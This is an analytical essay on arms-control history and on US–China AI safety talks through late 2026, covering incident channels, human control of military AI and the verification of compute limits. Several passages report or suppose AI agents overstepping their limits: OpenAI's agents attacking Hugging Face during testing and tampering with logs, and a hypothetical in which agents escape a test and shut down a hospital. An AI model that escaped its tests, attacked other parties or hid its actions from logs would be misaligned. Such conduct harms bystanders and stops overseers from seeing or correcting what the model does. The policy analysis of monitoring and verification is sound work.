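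The Moscow Treaty and New START differed in more than the president's reputation. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, between the two treaties. New START also had new inspection rules for senators to examine, while the Moscow Treaty relied on existing ones, and Republicans and Democrats were further apart by 2010. In the model, dislike of the president's party raises the price in the same way as hawkishness, so the study cannot be used to work out how much of the $85 billion was due to each.

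New START survived three changes of president. Trump declined to extend it in his first term, but Joe Biden extended it for five years almost as soon as he took office. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired in February 2026.

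A president who wanted an AI agreement with China might have to make similar concessions at home, perhaps more money for military AI or stricter enforcement of chip controls. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the extra weapons spending that Carter and Obama promised. Beijing might object, because military AI could draw on the same chips and research that the agreement was meant to limit.

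### Agreements that need little trust

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline, which at first carried teletype messages. Neither country had to give up a weapon or believe what the other wrote. The two governments encrypted the messages with a commercially available machine, so neither had to reveal its own codes. Leaders used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to reduce the risk that either would misunderstand the other's naval movements. It cost so little and was so useful in a crisis that later governments modernised it and kept it even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

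In the partial test ban of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They had failed to agree on a complete ban because underground explosions could be hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered no more than three. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive material that other countries could detect from far away, so a ban on those tests needed no inspectors.

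The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with Henry Jackson's support. To satisfy the military, Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests and preparations to resume testing in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union cheated. These preparations limited what the United States could lose, which raised the payoff for holding back alone in the trust formula. The treaty is still in force after many changes of government, partly because it let both countries keep developing weapons. Each conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

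### How much an inspector can see

Rivals that fear cheating could in principle let inspectors look everywhere, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they usually refuse. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but it may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both countries.

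In their model, one state is tempted to build a weapon secretly. It has a chance λ of succeeding in each period, and the other state has a chance τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be the total benefit of having a deal, *k* the cost of trying to build the weapon, and *G* the gain from succeeding instead of being caught and punished. Leaving out the small discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

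[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 70 and *k* is 1. If λ is 0.1, the other state needs at least a 22 percent chance of catching an attempt. If the weapon is quicker to build and λ is 0.2, the other state needs at least a 56 percent chance. Suppose also that inspections that catch more than 40 percent of attempts would expose the inspected state to attack. The two states can then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the quicker one, even though both would be better off with a deal.

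Rivals can avoid the risks of inspections if they can monitor each other without them. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, but the British government feared that they would also discover how short of military supplies it was. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972 because by then satellites could count missile silos.

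The intermediate-range missiles covered by the INF Treaty were harder to count because they moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Moscow could still have hidden some cheating, but Washington judged the risk acceptable.

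Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors most often at his palaces and at the offices of his security service. This looked almost exactly like cheating, and American officials thought he was hiding weapons. But he had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was reportedly using their visits to contact people plotting against him.

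According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the inspection problem caused. Their account of the INF Treaty also relies on both governments deciding that inspections had become less dangerous, and the governments might have decided this because they already wanted a deal.

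Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics makes arms control difficult only because states refuse inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. The Moscow Treaty is evidence against this. Senator John Kerry called its verification provisions a "gaping hole", but hawks approved it easily because they trusted Bush. Hawks' distrust and states' refusal of thorough inspections can each block a deal independently. The second problem seems likely to be severe for AI, since the same chips serve civilian and military purposes and an inspector might learn valuable commercial or military secrets.

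### Whether the agreements changed anything

Sceptics think these agreements only recorded what both sides already wanted. NIPP (2026), a paper from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, draws on the strategist Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) to argue that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. It adds that the United States tends to keep observing an agreement long after its rivals have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Governments may also use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes the Nixon administration as seeking both advantage and stability in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

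History supports much of this. The test ban left both countries free to test underground, and New START came with a promise of new weapons. Reagan first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Moscow refused until it had a leader who wanted to reduce the arms race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in current efforts, too, both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

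The assurance game shows that two countries can want the same outcome and still fail to reach it. An agreement can help distrustful countries by defining what counts as cheating and giving each a way to check for it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and New START with making the rivalry between Washington and Moscow more predictable. Reagan disliked SALT II, but he had a submarine dismantled to stay within its limits.

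The sceptics are more convincing about how agreements end. Russia apparently came to value a new cruise missile more than the INF Treaty, and it stopped New START inspections while at war with a country the United States was arming. Inspectors can detect such a change but not prevent it. The hotline and the partial test ban have lasted much longer, largely because neither has required a government to give up anything it considered vital.

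## American and Chinese talks on AI safety since 2024

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the dangers of AI in 2024, then let them lapse and restarted them in 2026. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents and, less formally, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit the AI systems either country builds.

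### From Geneva to Lima

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and authorised talks on AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. China's public summary of the meeting also mentioned its objections to American restrictions, so the evidence that export controls came up isn't only American.

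Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. They had some reason for suspicion, because Washington had been restricting China's access to AI chips since 2022. Sullivan also says they were less interested in AGI than the Americans were, and therefore thought loss of control had little to do with China's plans. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China was simply behind, and doubts that it was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks.

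Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the American election. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published wording covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise its president. Journalists often describe the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command.

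In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was a weak signal of either government's intentions, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. Neither government accepted inspections. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the promise mainly for showing that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

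### The lapse and the return

Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. No treaty required the talks, so the new administration could let them lapse. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI governance at a summit in Paris. That September a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li.

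Claude Mythos Preview changed this in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing over the model's ability to break into computer systems had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to begin talks.

The two governments may have feared different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be about keeping such models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. Beijing also had to worry about what the American government might do with Mythos. They could still agree to talk, because neither had to accept the other's view of the danger.

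The talks met considerable resistance in Washington. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the governments had announced few details by July. In mid-September Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate, and Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax". Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington looked entirely unlikely. He thought a stalemate probably suited both presidents.

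The meeting took place a few days later, on 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence, after three paragraphs on the trade talks. The Chinese commerce ministry then described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

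The approaching summit was probably the main reason the two sides met when they did. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also given them a recent example of what could go wrong. Bessent discussed the attack the next day, in an interview covered by Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents, and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He also said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. They hoped to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control.

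Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at the White House that week, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than people.

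The trade negotiators, Bessent and He, have advantages as hosts for these talks because they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But China turned the Geneva talks towards export controls even when trade officials were not in charge, and it can do so more easily when the same people are also negotiating over tariffs and chips. A trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

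### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

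The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI. He said in an interview that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi could have meant civilian AI, military AI or both.

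Neither government has said how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has little control over the decision, even though a human is involved.

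It is unclear whether the separate round of the AI dialogue took place by the end of November. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave its date as 27 November and described preparations for the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, was still discussing what the next round should cover. No reliable account of a session on the 27th, or of any results, seems to have appeared by the start of December. The two presidents did discuss AI at the Shenzhen summit, but that does not replace a working meeting on how to run the channel.

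### Opinion in Congress

Members of Congress do not divide by party over AI talks with China. After the May summit, Semafor asked three senators about such talks. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them because he thought the two leading AI powers should agree on some limits. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was wary because he doubted that China could be trusted and expected it to use talks to steal technology.

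In 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI systems for government evaluation. Hawley had earlier proposed a ban on American companies' AI research with Chinese partners. The two senators, though from different parties, therefore both want stricter control of AI at home and distrust cooperation with Beijing.

Other members of Congress see a shared interest with China. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, as saying two days after the midterm elections that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue agents hacking its systems any more than Americans did. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was not commenting on the talks, but a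 lasting ban would be hard to defend at home if China had not accepted one too.

Support from a handful of members of Congress suggests that a president of either party could find supporters for talks in both parties, which recent presidents could not do for most treaties. It does not show how Congress would vote. The incident channel needs no Senate approval, but Congress could help it by requiring companies to report incidents, or hinder it by restricting contact with Chinese officials.

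### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents break out of a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States but not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered it. An incident channel would let Washington quickly explain that the attack was an accident and help Beijing stop it.

The company would first have to tell its own government. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has part of such a system. California requires developers to report serious incidents to a state agency, but the federal government conducts diplomacy. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. Those rules were written mainly for operators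 whose own systems are harmed, and may not cover a company whose AI agents attack someone else.

The governments would then need a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. A high threshold may delay the warning until after serious harm, such as a hospital shutdown, but a low one could produce so many alerts that officials stop paying attention.

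Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have a strong interest in reporting accidents, since silence may look like guilt. They have much less interest in reporting an attack by their own intelligence services, and their interest in reporting an attack by criminals is somewhere in between. Sisson would have both leaders told quickly about anything that affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Triolo would give the routine work to technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

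An invented example shows how a warning might help. Suppose Beijing at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the hospital attack was deliberate. It believes Washington would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and after 30 percent of deliberate attacks as a cover story. Beijing should then lower its estimate to about 8 percent if a warning arrives and raise it to 64 percent if none does.

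Washington's silence after an accident is so alarming to Beijing because Beijing expects the channel to work. But OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, and the agents had tampered with the logs. If American companies noticed and reported only half of the accidents that Beijing expected them to report, Washington would stay silent after many accidents, and Beijing might mistake one for an attack. Each government should therefore be frank about how much its companies can detect, and companies' ability to monitor their own agents matters as much as the channel between the governments.

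A useful alert also has to omit details that the other government does not need. Officials in Beijing would want to know which systems the agents had reached and how to recognise and block the agents, but they would not need the model's design or a list of the security flaws it had found elsewhere. Some details, such as how an agent entered a network, can help a defender close the gap but can also help an attacker exploit it somewhere else. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two governments protect such information.

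On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American and Chinese governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Cold War hotline also began with modest technology and aims, but its designers did not have to define an incident because leaders used it when they wanted to.

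### What a stricter agreement could check

A government would gain little by ignoring an incident channel, but cheating on a limit to AI development might give it a decisive lead. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI wants the United States and China to monitor each other so that neither builds AI that improves itself. Most proposals for such monitoring start with computing power, because companies need many specialised chips to train the most advanced models, and chips and data centres are easier to detect than ideas.

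*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The proposed agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what the leading models of 2023 probably needed. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

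Suppose an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Sixteen hidden chips would then take about five years to reach the banned level, but 1,000 would take about a month. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing a few chips, but not a warehouse full of them. More efficient training methods would weaken this protection. If researchers could get the same results with a tenth of the computing, the 16 chips would need six months instead of five years.

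A developer could also let inspectors check what its declared chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training and records the data it used between them. Inspectors repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the intervals concealed forbidden work, inspectors who repeated 20 intervals would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one that did. To protect the developer's secrets, a sealed computer that both countries trusted could do the comparison and report only whether the records matched.

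The table sets out the main checks. The last column reflects the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between catching cheating and exposing weaknesses.

| Check | What it could find | What it could miss | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Little beyond what spies already see |
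| Counts at chip factories | How many new chips a country makes | Old stocks and smuggled chips | Production methods and the share of defective chips |
| Visits to data centres | The number and type of chips | Work done after the inspectors leave | Layout, customers and security weaknesses |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Large training runs, or chips that have moved | Chips without the device | Potentially a great deal, if the device has a hidden function |
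| Records and repeated training | False accounts of declared runs | Runs on undeclared chips | Training methods and data, unless the check is sealed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and their purpose | Projects known to very few people | State secrets, or the names of possible recruits |

Satellites raise the least fear of spying, because both countries already use them, but they also provide the least information. Inspections inside data centres provide more information but are more threatening. An American company may worry that inspectors will help Chinese competitors. Chinese leaders may worry that a list of their data centres would give the American military targets.

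Devices in chips could make some of these visits unnecessary, but each government would have to trust the devices. China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips when it summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the H20 chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes putting a secure processor alongside the AI chip and letting outsiders examine its design. That would help, but inspecting a design does not show that the factory followed it, so each country would also want to test finished chips.

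No single method of checking compliance has to be perfect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, three based on hardware and three on people. If the six were fully independent and each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. A determined government would try to defeat several at once, so the true figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices involved.

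Some promises would remain almost impossible to check. Inspectors cannot count research ideas, and a model may have abilities its developers have not discovered. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that humans control military AI, because an army could change the software as soon as they left. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, though the presidents found it easier to accept.

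Abiri suggests that the next talks take up a more modest subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies and tell the other what it requires, without letting foreign inspectors in. China already has a process for approving releases, and the Trump administration moved towards a looser one in the summer of 2026. But duties that only have to be met before release could miss dangerous behaviour during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents while OpenAI was still testing a model.

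### Contacts that survived the break

Researchers kept meeting while the governments did not. The longest-running channel is a privately funded dialogue on AI and security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, paid for by foundations. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. In August 2024 the participants published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. A shared glossary would help anyone trying to agree on what counts as an incident.

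The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants discussed AI systems that deceive people. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has published joint research with the Carnegie Endowment. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI.

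Li's essay for China Focus argues that this research cooperation survived Trump's return to office and even intensified. The long list of meetings and papers is better evidence that cooperation continued than that it grew, because it does not compare the amount of contact before and after his return. Li contrasts AI with climate change, where cooperation depended on the support of the two countries' leaders and shrank when that support disappeared. Unofficial AI meetings need no government budget or approval on the American side, and researchers in both countries worry about many of the same technical failures.

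Meetings that do not depend on governments may also have little influence on them. Li finds no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency, NIST, and says that the Americans who attend these dialogues have little contact with those who advise Congress on competing with China. Researchers in China are often closer to their government, which gives them influence but leaves foreigners unsure whether their opinions are independent. Li proposes regular contact between participants and the standards bodies of both countries.

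The essay also predicted that the two governments might not agree on a framework for AI cooperation during Trump's presidency. They announced one within months, and according to the public record, this was because of Mythos and the summits rather than researchers. The researchers' work may be more useful now, because officials who have agreed to discuss testing and incidents will need ready-made definitions and methods.

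### The case against talks

Critics fear that China will use talks to catch up. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing could win concessions by arguing that it is behind, as it has in other negotiations. Many American officials now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity agreement under Barack Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. If the United States paused while diplomats argued over the terms, it could lose part of its lead and get nothing in return.

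This is a strong argument against pausing before China has accepted a similar limit, but a weak reason to oppose an incident channel, because no American company has to slow down while the two governments agree on how to report accidents. Washington has also kept competing during the talks, and it introduced new chip controls in November.

Another objection is that talks would help China steal technology. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving them. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites. This copying works by questioning a model many thousands of times, so diplomats discussing incident thresholds would give the copiers little help. The risk would grow if the two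 countries exchanged detailed test results, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability may also show how to produce it.

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, thinks the United States can learn more from talks than it stands to lose. She argues, Chow reports, that talks give Washington a look at China's progress and failures, and help it understand Chinese vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. This argument may persuade hawks in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to say as little as possible.

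The hardest objection to answer is that Beijing might break its promises, and a 2015 agreement on hacking is a useful test. Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not support the online theft of trade secrets. The security company FireEye then reported fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in 2014 and may have had more to do with Xi's reorganisation of the army. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, but it had no inspections to settle whether China was complying and no agreed penalty if it wasn't.

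The understanding on military AI has the same weakness and is not in writing. The incident channel depends less on trust, since both countries want to avoid a war over an accident, and a government that never receives an alert can stop relying on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either country to accept a limit.
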